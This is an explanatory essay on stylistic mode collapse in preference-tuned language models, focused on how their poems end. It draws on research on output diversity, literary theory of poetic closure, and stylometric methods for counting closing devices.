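# Detecting formulaic endings and stylistic mode collapse in the creative writing of preference-tuned language models

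## What does it mean for a model's writing to collapse in style?

In stylistic mode collapse, a language model's outputs concentrate on a few ways of writing. The pattern is visible only across many outputs. A chatbot can write a competent poem about a harbour and another about a divorce, but someone who reads forty more will start to notice the same words, turns of phrase and kind of last line. Researchers link this narrowing to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, especially the part that relies on human preferences.

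### Sampling and temperature

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these along a whole text gives the probability of that text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over all possible poems, nearly all of them extremely improbable. To sample a poem, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities for the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. One poem is a single draw, so it is weak evidence about the distribution.

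Temperature controls how often a model picks tokens other than the likeliest one. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the last word of a poem could be "light" (60%), "home" (30%) or "oranges" (10%). A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Near zero, the poem almost always ends on "light". Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so if training has made "oranges" less likely than a thousand nonsensical tokens, raising the temperature makes those tokens more likely too. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

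### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, so it does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

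Three further kinds of training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts and answers. In preference fine-tuning, people or another model compare answers and pick the better one. Two common methods use these choices: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to them and then trains the language model to score well on it, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers by automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style. No automatic check can distinguish a good elegy from a bad one, so the model's taste in poems has to come from the SFT examples or the comparisons.

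The tuning improves the writing, at least when each piece is judged on its own. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy) from each stage of training. On story prompts, an AI judge preferred the two fully tuned assistants to the base model more than 97% of the time. On the same prompts, sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 wholly different stories, but after tuning, sixteen stories were only about as varied as 2.6.

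### Ten closing lines

The following lines are invented. Suppose that one model wrote ten short poems on ten subjects, and that they ended like this:

1. A harbour: *and the water keeps the shape of every boat.*
2. A grandmother's kitchen: *The kettle cools. The room still holds her warmth.*
3. A divorce: *Two cups on the shelf, keeping their distance, keeping the light.*
4. First snow: *By noon the plough had been, and that was that.*
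5. A stopped watch: *and in its small dark it still holds the hour.*
6. A lost dog: *The gate stays open. The garden keeps his name.*
7. A bus journey: *We got off at the wrong stop and bought oranges.*
8. A father's coat: *I put it on. The sleeves still hold his arms.*
9. An orchard: *and the ladder keeps its place against the light.*
10. An exam: *Pencils down, said the man. Nobody moved.*

In seven of the ten endings, a thing or a place keeps or holds something. Someone who reads only the poem about the watch can't see this repetition and may think its ending is rather good. A search for copied phrases would also find nothing, because no three words in a row occur twice in the list.

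If human poets end one poem in ten this way, one such ending is unremarkable, but seven or more in a set of ten would occur by chance only about once in 110,000 sets. That figure overstates the evidence, because the reader chose the pattern after seeing the lines, and anyone who looks long enough will find some pattern in any ten lines. A fair test would choose the pattern first and then count it in new poems. Still, the example shows how a model can be released with this fault, since a single poem doesn't reveal it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, similarly argues that tuning makes the default output of commercial systems more polished, while the loss of diversity is visible only across a whole corpus.

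### Four kinds of sameness

The complaint that a model "repeats itself" covers several different faults, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A model can get stuck in a loop within a single text. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from March 2023, shows a story that endlessly repeats an exchange about being "a slave to the status quo". A reader can catch this by reading the text once. The post reports such loops more often from the base model than from the tuned one, at a low temperature of 0.3, whereas stylistic collapse tends to be more common in tuned models.

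A model's answers to the same prompt can resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Some of that similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also score above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt do so two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than the 79% figure suggests.

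Sameness across prompts is harder to explain away. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", a rate that the choice of subjects can't explain. The ten invented lines above show this kind of sameness too.

Finally, different models can resemble each other. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, prompted four models from four developers for a story 20,000 times in total, using five near-identical wordings. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse. Matthews and Hamilton found the word "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. But a model can also repeat itself in ways that others don't. In the same poems, "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of those from the Gemma 3 models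 and in no more than 2% of any other model's.

### Where the name comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as many different random inputs leading to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a batch of images may share the same colours or include several views of the same dog.

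A "mode" is a peak in a probability distribution. Real photographs form a distribution with many peaks, and a collapsed generator covers only some of them. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that this happens because, against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every input into whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. RLHF also trains a generator against a learned model that scores its outputs, so there is some basis for borrowing the term "mode collapse", though RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

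With text, "collapse" nearly always means partial collapse, in which a few answers dominate but others still appear. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, they saw two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than usual.

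A GAN is supposed to match its training images, so any missing peak is a failure. The comparison with assistants is limited because nobody wants an assistant to match its base model. Anyone claiming stylistic collapse therefore has to say whether the outputs are narrower than those of the base model or than a human baseline (a matched set of texts by people).

### Model collapse is something else

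"Model collapse" is a different process, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as degeneration across successive models, each trained on text that earlier ones produced. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Quality fell, though only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round.

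Stylistic mode collapse can appear in one model after one round of tuning on human judgments, without any such chain. The literature nonetheless confuses it with model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse". Matthews and Hamilton write that the literature treats mode collapse as catastrophic, and cite Shumailov's paper for this claim. The two processes are connected, because tuned models' prose ends up on the web and in other models' training data, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

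### First reports, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, the forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a pseudonymous researcher called janus at the company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's untuned GPT-3 model, davinci, with an instruction-following one, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time, that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. When asked for a random number up to 100, it favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the stock reply until it became incoherent.

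Janus also edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model finish it. After janus inserted a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model still produced the same final sentence word for word, beginning "Ultimately, it is up to the individual to decide". At least one other edit broke the pattern. The post also includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. While he was there, staff accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story they gave it to continue ended up at a wedding party. The edits are hand-picked examples and the anecdote is hearsay, but both concern endings.

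The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Less than two weeks later, janus retracted that in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, having learned that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. Commenters there relayed OpenAI's later account that it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI's RLHF model was the next one, text-davinci-003. The top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so SFT may have copied patterns that RLHF had created, but outsiders could not check this. Text-davinci-002 was also not tuned directly from davinci, but probably from code-davinci-002. The post is decent evidence that tuning changed the output drastically, but it can't reliably show which kind of tuning was responsible.

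The March 2023 post then tested text-davinci-003 and found no fixation on 97, and no consistent pattern of lower entropy (less spread-out probabilities) in tuned models. One commenter was unconvinced. They had spent hours on Japanese verse with text-davinci-003 and got only "hopelessly Hallmarkesque" poems, while text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and forms. Their better argument was that next-token entropy would miss this kind of collapse, because a model can have plenty of options at every word and still end every story with a wedding.

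*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) provides quantitative rather than anecdotal evidence of collapse. It analyses 4,374 stories from three tuned OpenAI models, one story for each combination of model, type of story, intended reader, style of instruction and four traits of the supposed author, such as gender and education. When software grouped the stories by shared vocabulary, those from the newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, fell into recognisable groups far more than those from the older two, and names such as Amara and Rachel recurred regardless of the supposed author. The study had no base model and no human stories for comparison, so it shows that one tuned model produced less varied stories than two others, but not how far any of them had moved from its base model.

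### Why look at endings

Endings are short and easy to find in a finished poem, and the last lines of a thousand poems fit on a few dozen pages. Critics have spent decades describing closural devices, the features that make a text feel finished rather than merely stopped, such as a final couplet or a mention of death. Researchers can therefore use categories that predate the models' writing, which guards against the problem in the ten-line example. Texts that develop differently can also reach the same ending, as in the wedding party example.

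Endings are harder to isolate than openings. A base model may continue past the end of a poem into other text, as Llama did after naming the president, so researchers have to decide where the poem ended. Length limits can also remove endings. Hamilton capped stories at 400 tokens, around 300 words, which would cut off the ending of any longer story. Openings avoid both problems, which may be part of why researchers have paid them more attention. Matthews and Hamilton tallied the first three words of each of their 1.1 million poems, but not the last lines.

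## How does a poem signal that it is ending?

Much of the vocabulary for describing how poems end comes from Barbara Herrnstein Smith's *Poetic Closure* (1968), which catalogues devices that a reader can point to on the page. Italiano (2018), in *Sounding Ends and Endings*, finds only one earlier treatment of the subject outside the manuals of versification, a short 1963 essay in which the critic I. A. Richards compared a poem growing towards its end to a developing embryo.

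Smith begins by distinguishing concluding from stopping. A telephone stops ringing and the wind stops blowing, but "a poem or a piece of music concludes".

### Why a pattern has to change

In Smith's account, a reader treats a poem's pattern as a hypothesis and tests it line by line. In a poem of rhymed couplets, for example, the reader expects another couplet after the first three or four, and each new one confirms the expectation. But nothing in the pattern makes the tenth couplet a better place to stop than the ninth, so the poet has to change the pattern at the end or choose a form, such as the sonnet, whose length the reader already knows. Smith calls this change "the terminal modification of a formal principle" and counts it among the most common sources of closure.

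Smith's definition of closure, which Italiano quotes, is a modification of structure that makes the absence of further text the most probable next event, and so "creates in the reader the expectation of nothing". A language model also assigns a probability to its end marker, so this definition fits machines better than most literary theory does. But Smith means the reader's expectation, not a model's probability, and her theory depends on what readers feel.

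She sorts the elements of a poem into two kinds. Formal elements, such as rhyme, alliteration and syllabic metre, arise from the physical nature of words. Thematic elements arise from their meaning, and only someone who knows the language can respond to them. Tichy (2004), in *Annotations for Poetic Closure*, a set of notes for a university poetry course, quotes the definition and lists the devices. Besides formal and thematic structure, the list includes "special terminal features", which a poet can add to the end of almost any poem, whatever its structure.

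### Formal structure

In a Shakespearean sonnet, the first twelve lines rhyme alternately (*abab cdcd efef*), so each rhyme arrives two lines after the word it matches. In the final couplet (*gg*), it arrives in the next line. Sonnet 18 ends "So long lives this, and this gives life to thee", where "thee" rhymes with "see" in the line before. The contrast is starker when Shakespeare ends a scene of blank verse, which is unrhymed, with a rhymed couplet, as he often does.

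The Spenserian stanza has eight lines of ten syllables and a ninth of twelve. John Keats used it for "The Eve of St. Agnes", a story of eloping lovers that ends with the death of an old man who prays for others: "For aye unsought for slept among his ashes cold." The two extra syllables slow the line down, but they also slow the last line of the other 41 stanzas. A reader therefore needs the images of sleep, ashes and cold, as well as the long line, to recognize that the whole poem is over.

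A poet can also depart from the norm shortly before the end and then return to it. Smith's example is William Blake's "Auguries of Innocence", which is 132 lines long and nearly all in four-beat couplets. Line 127, "Which was born in a night, to perish in a night", is much too long for the metre, and the two couplets that begin there share a single rhyme. The last couplet is regular again, with its own rhyme. Smith argues that the disturbance creates a slight tension that the final couplet resolves.

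A poem with a frame repeats its opening at the end. The last stanza of Blake's "The Tyger" repeats the first almost word for word, but "Could frame thy fearful symmetry" becomes "Dare frame". A reader who recognises the stanza can take the repetition as a sign that the poem is ending.

Free verse has no metre to change, but it can signal its ending by changing the length of its lines. Smith points to Walt Whitman's "Vigil strange I kept on the field one night", in which a soldier sits beside a dead comrade until dawn. After many long, loose lines, the last is abruptly short: "And buried him where he fell."

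### Thematic structure

A list poses the same problem as a run of couplets. Smith calls such a structure paratactic because the poet could reorder the parts or add more without doing much damage. Robert Herrick's "The Argument of his Book" lists the things he writes and sings about, from brooks and blossoms to the fairy king, and it could run for as long as he had subjects. He ends with hell and then heaven, and adds that he hopes "to have it after all". Little could follow heaven on such a list. Smith also notices that "hope" is the only new verb in a poem that otherwise uses just "write" and "sing".

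In a sequential structure the order matters, and the ending can be the last step. The steps may follow each other in time, like Whitman's night and dawn, or in logic. In "To His Coy Mistress", Andrew Marvell argues that endless time would excuse the lady's reluctance, but that the lovers don't have endless time. He completes the argument by concluding that they should act now.

Other poems follow a speaker's thoughts as they wander or argue with each other, which Smith calls associative and dialectic structures. These poems are harder to end because the thoughts may not reach a conclusion. Keats's "Ode to a Nightingale" ends with a question, "Do I wake or sleep?" Smith sees no special difficulty in this, because she thinks a speaker can remain in doubt while other features of the poem give the reader enough stability to accept the ending.

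### Special terminal features

Smith associates closure with an impression of truth, as though the last words had the "settled finality" of something self-evident. The simplest way to create that impression is an unqualified assertion, without a "perhaps" or "sometimes". Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" ends by equating beauty with truth and declaring "that is all / Ye know on earth, and all ye need to know." Myers reports in *How Poems Work* that Smith called the ode "the most securely closed poem ever written".

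Epigrammatic balance makes a sentence sound complete by contrasting its parts. Richard Lovelace's "To Lucasta, Going to the Wars" ends with "I could not love thee, dear, so much, / Lov'd I not honour more." The sentence contrasts love with honour and "so much" with "more", and it needs its second half to complete both the sense and the rhythm.

A closural allusion is a mention of something that is itself an ending. Death is the obvious example, as with the burial in Whitman's poem, and sleep often stands in for it, as in "The Eve of St. Agnes". Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach" ends in darkness, "Where ignorant armies clash by night". A departure can also signal the end. John Milton's "Lycidas", an elegy for a drowned friend, ends as the shepherd who has been singing gets up to leave for "fresh Woods, and Pastures new".

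A poem seldom uses only one of these devices. The couplet of Sonnet 18 consists of twenty one-syllable words, and Smith lists monosyllabic words as a sign of control when the metre is regular. Both lines begin with "So long". The couplet makes an unqualified claim, and its "this" refers to the poem itself, which Smith calls reflexive reference. Because the devices usually occur together, the presence of any one is a poor guide to how firmly a poem closes.

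### Weak closure and anti-closure

In the passages that Myers quotes, Smith says that relatively weak closure can be more successful than firm closure if it suits the design of the whole poem. It fails when the relation between the structure and the conclusion is "deficient, defective, or spurious". Tichy's notes list Smith's ways of avoiding too much finality, including a question, a contradiction, an irrelevant remark and a refusal to comment.

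Isaac Rosenberg's "Break of Day in the Trenches" (1916) ends with a soldier saying that the poppy behind his ear is safe, "Just a little white with the dust." The dust hints at burial, but "just a little" keeps the line from becoming a pronouncement. Smith argues that ending without an assertion "heightens the apparent significance of everything else in the poem". Tichy compares the effect to a painting without a focal point.

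In anti-closure, the poet goes further and resists any sense of an ending. Smith associated this with modern verse and explained it partly through the history of poetic forms. Romantic poets wrote poems of inner argument that reach no firm resolution, as Shakespeare had sometimes done. Later poets left the reader to supply more and more of a poem's context, and wrote monologues that break off or just record a process. Smith also linked anti-closure to a change in belief, writing that open endings "convey doubt, tentativeness" and challenge "the moral or intellectual legitimacy of final words". Where people distrust language itself, an inconclusive ending can even be more stable than a conclusive one.

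### Does the form do the work?

Fabb (2016), in *Processing Effort and Poetic Closure*, agrees that form often changes at the end of a poem but denies that the change directly causes closure. Fabb reexamined Smith's examples and found both tightening and loosening. Blake had already doubled his rhymes in four earlier places, once just before line 127, so a reader might expect the doubling by then. Herrick's last lines contain the poem's only parenthesis, which loosens the syntax where Smith heard it tighten. Whitman's short last line goes against a principle from research on folk verse that the longest in a series of unequal groups should come last.

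Smith allows that some poems close through theme rather than form, and calls this "hidden closure". Fabb reasonably replies that such cases weaken the claim that form causes closure.

Fabb's alternative draws on relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of communication, in which people expect the effort of interpreting something to be worthwhile. Any change of form, towards order or away from it, makes the reader work harder and look for a thought that justifies the effort. One such thought is "this poem has closure", particularly if the poem's meaning also suggests closure. On this view the reader infers closure, whereas Smith treats it as a distinct kind of experience.

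The best experimental evidence in Fabb's article comes from Reuven Tsur and colleagues, who in 1991 tested four-line stanzas like those of the *Rubaiyat*. They predicted that the rhyme scheme AABA would shut the stanza "with a 'click'". Readers judged stanzas rhymed AAAA to be about equally closed, which suggests that the sense of closure came mostly from the meaning. The experiment can't show that form never matters, because it used only very short texts and both versions end on a rhyme. Fabb's explanation also risks being too broad, since if loosening counts as well as tightening, almost any last line contains a change that could prompt the reader to look for closure.

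Some of this disagreement arises because the line between form and theme is unclear. Smith treats syntax as thematic, yet her reading of Herrick depends on the syntax tightening together with the rhythm, and Fabb treats a missing verb in "Lycidas" as a disruption of form. Rhyme can also involve theme. Seventeenth-century poets often paired "womb" with "tomb", which links the words' meanings as well as their sounds. Smith called closure the "complex product of both formal and thematic elements". Her two categories are useful for sorting devices, but formal and thematic devices shouldn't be expected to act separately.

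### The line with nothing after it

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in "The End of the Poem", a lecture he gave in Geneva in 1995, that the last line of a poem is, strictly speaking, not verse. He defined poetry by the possibility of enjambment, the running of a sentence past the end of a line. Prose isn't divided into verse lines, so it can't have enjambment. A poem's last line can't have it either, because no line follows. Agamben described this as a crisis for the whole poem.

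Italiano points out that Smith and Agamben disagree about endings where sound and sense settle together. Smith sees successful closure, while Agamben sees the poem collapsing into prose. Agamben makes an exception for endings that, in Dante's words, "fall, rhymed, into silence". Italiano objects that unrhymed verse also has sound and rhythm, and that a final rhyme is more likely to ease the tension between sound and sense by giving readers what they expected. Watkin (2007), in *Agamben's Theory Cont*, adds that modern poets place gaps all over the page, so the end is no longer "the only big deal".

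Taken literally, Agamben's argument implies that the last lines of many good poems are prose. But it explains why poets treat the last line differently, since it is the only line that can't depend on a line after it.

In *Ends of the Lyric* (1996), the critic Timothy Bahti argued that many lyrics don't really end because they send the reader back to the beginning. Italiano reports that Bahti attributed this mainly to chiasmus, a crosswise arrangement of paired words. "Beauty is truth, truth beauty" is a chiasmus, and it appears in the next-to-last line of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which Smith considered the most securely closed poem of all. The two critics can both be right, but if the same device can either close a poem or send the reader back to its beginning, a list of devices can't by itself show whether a poem is closed.

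### The case against closure

Lyn Hejinian, a founder of the experimental "language writing" movement in California, objected to closure as an ideal. Her essay *The Rejection of Closure*, which began as a talk in 1983, contrasts a closed text, in which every element directs the reader towards a single reading, with an open one that invites the reader to take part. She criticises the closure of "the coercive, epiphanic mode in some contemporary lyric poetry", which casts the poet as guardian of the truth. She writes that "closure is a fiction" in both this poetry and detective stories, though she is kinder to detective stories, which are closed but calming.

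Hejinian accepts that a poem can have a form. She praises Bernadette Mayer's *Midwinter Day*, which begins at dawn on 22 December 1978 and stops late that night because the day is over. By Smith's standard the work stops without concluding, as Mayer intended. In *Continuing Against Closure* (2001), Hejinian extends the argument to ethics. People speak of a victim's "right to closure", but she finds that the act that supplies it, such as an execution, is often hard to tell from vengeance.

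As Myers points out, her argument is mostly about interpretation and only indirectly about last lines. A poem can end decisively and still leave its meaning open. Critics have argued for two centuries about what the end of the "Grecian Urn" means and even about who is speaking.

### In the text or in the reader's training?

Fabb (2024), in *Endings are created by interpretations which exploit our knowledge*, distinguishes the last part of a text, which is a fact about the text, from its ending, which readers infer. The last word of *Jane Eyre* is "Jesus", but many readers would place the ending earlier, at "Reader, I married him", where the love story is resolved. On Fabb's reading, a folktale in the Burushaski language ends when the hero pegs a demon into a boulder, although two more sentences explain that the boulder is still there. The cues for an ending vary between genres and cultures.

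Smith would have had few objections to this. Following the music theorist Leonard Meyer, she held that people learn what counts as complete, and that this standard changes with genre and period.

Research on particular traditions supports her. Roberts, Dunn and Fowler's *Classical Closure* (1997) was the first large-scale study of closure in Greek and Latin literature. The later essays in *The Door Ajar*, reviewed by Robiano, examine false closure, where a text seems to end and then goes on. *Ritual and the poetics of closure in Flavian literature* (2023) examines religious practices in the closing sections of Roman works, a cue that a modern reader could easily miss. Vincent's *Queer Lyrics* (2003) treats difficulty and closure in American poetry as techniques that queer poets developed, in a line from Whitman through Hart Crane and Marianne Moore to John Ashbery and Jack Spicer. A way of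 ending can belong to a tradition, and a reader from outside that tradition may misread it.

A line may also sound final simply because it comes last. According to Watkin, Hejinian removed the last line of every lyric in her book *The Cell* because they were "too last-liney", then found that the new last lines had become last-liney too. This is a single anecdote, but Fabb's 2016 article contains a possible explanation. A reader's working memory may hold the final line or two after the poem stops, because no new line replaces them, and so they receive extra thought whatever they contain.

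Anyone can check a poem for closing devices such as a couplet or the word "night", but these signal an ending largely because readers have met them at the ends of other poems. They are also common in the last lines of human poems, so finding them in a model's poems proves little without a human baseline.

### One poem and many

All 154 of Shakespeare's sonnets end in a rhymed couplet. This is a convention of the form he chose, so the repetition isn't a fault. He uses the couplets for different purposes. In Sonnet 18 the speaker promises the beloved a kind of immortality, in Sonnet 73 he ends on the thought of parting, and in Sonnet 130 he takes back twelve lines of rude remarks about a woman's looks. If he had promised immortality in all 154, readers would conclude that Shakespeare had a habit, even if a critic could defend each couplet on its merits. Endings with weak closure can also become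 a habit, as they would for a poet whose poems all trailed off in an image of dust.

Strong closure is a legitimate choice in a single poem and should be judged only by whether it suits that poem. But when a writer ends poems about a harbour, a stopped watch and a lost dog with the same closure, it reflects the writer's habits rather than the subjects.

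## How can the signs of an ending be counted?

Scholars have long counted writers' habits, mostly to determine who wrote a text, a practice called stylometry. Its most famous case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace assigned twelve disputed essays to Madison, largely based on small words such as "upon", which Hamilton used often and Madison rarely.

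*Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on common words such as "of": they carry little meaning, and authors use them without thinking. A poet who switches from writing about harbours to writing about divorce will need different nouns, but will probably use "of" about as often. Researchers typically take the 50 to 500 most frequent words and compare texts of the same genre.

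### Burrows's Delta

The standard way to compare two texts on these words is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002. It starts with the share of a text that each word takes up, *p*. Some words vary far more than others, so the next step converts each share to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below the average for the whole collection:

$$z_w(T)=\frac{p_w(T)-\mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

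Here $\mu_w$ is the average share of the word *w* across the collection and $\sigma_w$ is its standard deviation. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores over the *n* chosen words:

$$\Delta(T_1,T_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left|z_w(T_1)-z_w(T_2)\right|$$

In an invented collection, "and" makes up 3% of a text on average and "upon" 0.10%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05 percentage points. One poet uses "and" for 4% of words and "upon" for 0.05%, so the z-scores are +2 and −1. Another uses them for 3% and 0.15%, so the z-scores are 0 and +1. The two poets' z-scores differ by 2 for each word, so Delta is 2. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in "upon" therefore counts as much as a difference of 1 percentage point in "and".

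Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the averages cancel in Delta's subtraction, so each word's weight depends only on how much its frequency varies. They also break Delta down word by word, so a reader can see which words separate two texts. To attribute a disputed work, a researcher calculates its Delta from each candidate author's known writing and picks the candidate with the lowest score.

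### Why one ending is too short

The z-score for "and" doesn't describe a writer's style when it is calculated from a single eight-word last line, because one word changes it so much. In the invented collection, a line with one "and" has a z-score of +19, since the word makes up 12.5% of the line, while a line without "and" has a z-score of −6.

Longer samples reduce chance error, but slowly. If a writer's true rate for "and" is 3%, its share in a sample of *N* words typically differs from that rate by about $\sqrt{0.03\times0.97/N}$. For a couplet of sixteen words, this is 4.3 percentage points, more than eight times the standard deviation between texts. For 1,000 words, it is 0.54 points, so chance alone produces differences about as large as those Delta is meant to detect. For 5,000 words, it is 0.24 points.

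Experiments point to similar lengths. Eder's *Does Size Matter?* (2010) looked for the shortest sample that gives stable results. According to the website Computational Stylistics, attribution was poor for samples under 5,000 words, and more than 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* reports a lower minimum from Eder for Latin prose, about 2,500 words. Eder's later study, *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, lowered the minimum to under 2,000 words for texts with a clear authorial signal, though the method failed on a few novels at any length.

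Authorship can sometimes be detected in shorter texts. The survey also describes a German benchmark in which systems decide whether two texts share an author. The systems scored about 0.78 at 25 words and nearly 1 at 900, on a scale where always answering "yes" would earn 0.67 if half the pairs matched. Verse also has more features to count than prose. *Some Stylometric Remarks on Ovid's Heroides and the Epistula Sapphus* (2022) uses poetic features as well as fragments of words to analyze samples as small as twenty lines, though that is still ten couplets.

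Pooling closing lines from many poems gets around this problem. At eight words a line, a sample of 5,000 words requires 625 last lines, or about 310 final couplets. Kaplan and Blei (2007), in *A Computational Approach to Style in American Poetry*, found that pooling whole poems helped. William Carlos Williams's short poems varied a great deal individually, but when they merged each of two volumes into a single "poem", the volumes were only 54 units apart on their scale, whereas pairs of different poets averaged 94.

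Pooling, however, hides how much the endings vary. Five hundred varied endings can have the same average word frequencies as five hundred near-identical ones, so Delta could show that a model's closing lines differ from human ones without showing that they resemble each other. The usual preparation of the data can also remove evidence. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) drops pronouns from its word list, which is sensible for a novel but would hide a habit of ending on "we". For endings, it is better to record specific features in each poem and then pool the records.

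### From devices to features

Kaplan and Blei made a similar choice. They argued that word frequencies alone lose the structure on which poetic style depends, and had 84 measures available instead, from stanza length to several kinds of rhyme. None of these was specific to the end of the poem. Barbara Herrnstein Smith's closural devices would provide most of the features to measure there.

| Device | What to record for each poem | Main source of error |
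|---|---|---|
| Final couplet | Whether the last two lines rhyme, what kind of rhyme it is, and whether the rhyme scheme has changed | Old pronunciations and near rhymes |
| Change in line length or metre | Syllables and beats in the last line, minus the average for earlier lines | Syllables that a reader would run together |
| Return to the opening | Share of content words in the last line that also occur in the first line or stanza | Refrains that recur throughout |
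| Firm stop | Punctuation after the last word, and whether the line before runs on | Poets who use little punctuation |
| General statement | Present-tense claim about people or things in general, without "perhaps" | Stories told in the present tense |
| Shift to "we" | "We", "us" or "our" in the ending but not before it | A "we" that means two particular people |
| Closural allusion | Words for death, night, light or hope from a list fixed in advance | Synonyms, and other senses of the listed words |
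| Turn of feeling | Sentiment of the ending minus sentiment of the body | Irony, and too few words to score |

The shift to "we" counts as a sign of an ending because it widens a claim from one speaker to everybody, much as a general statement does. Light and hope are less obvious signs than death or night, but they count too because a poem can end with them as a consolation, and because "light" is so common in models' poems.

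The final full stop is nearly useless by itself, though it looks like the easiest sign to count. Most poets who punctuate put some mark after the last word. *Enjambment and the Poetic Line* (Houston, 2014) compares three ways to measure how lines and sentences fit together in Victorian verse: the ratio of lines to sentences, a scale based on the punctuation at line ends, and the same scale with parts of speech added. These measures are more informative for the line before last, where the poet had a real choice between stopping and running on.

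### One couplet, coded

Charlotte Smith's 1790s sonnet "Written Near a Port on a Dark Evening" describes a harbour lit only by the surf and the lamps of distant ships. Jacket2's *All volta*, a review of a book of fourteen-line poems by Lyn Hejinian, quotes the sonnet's last six lines. They compare the ship lights to the "fairy fires" that lead travellers astray on land, and then to the light of reason: "Such the dubious ray / That wavering reason lends, in life's long darkling way."

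"Ray" and "way" are a perfect rhyme, and the four lines before them rhyme alternately, so the ending passes both parts of the couplet test. The last line is also longer than the one before it. Anyone who pronounces "wavering" and "dubious" with two syllables will count ten syllables in the first line of the couplet and twelve in the second. A program that looks up each word in a dictionary will probably count eleven and thirteen. Both counts give a difference of two, which is a good reason to record differences instead of raw lengths.

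The poem begins "Huge vapours brood above the clifted shore", and the couplet repeats only "the" from that line, which isn't a content word. A coder who compared the whole opening stanza with the couplet would find "dark" in the second line and have to decide whether "darkling" counts as a repetition. The sonnet's last line continues a sentence from the line before and ends with a full stop.

The couplet makes a general statement about human reason. A program could easily miss it, because the main clause has no verb and the only finite verb in the last line, "lends", belongs to a relative clause. The couplet doesn't use "we". "Ray" and "darkling" are words of light and night, but a program searching only for the words "light", "dark" and "night" would miss both. The turn of feeling is doubtful, because the couplet is gloomy like the rest of the poem and mainly changes the subject, from ships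 to life.

That makes five features present, two absent and one in doubt. A simple program would probably find the rhyme, the long line and the full stop, but miss the statement and the words for light and dark. It would detect form better than theme, which would bias any comparison based on it.

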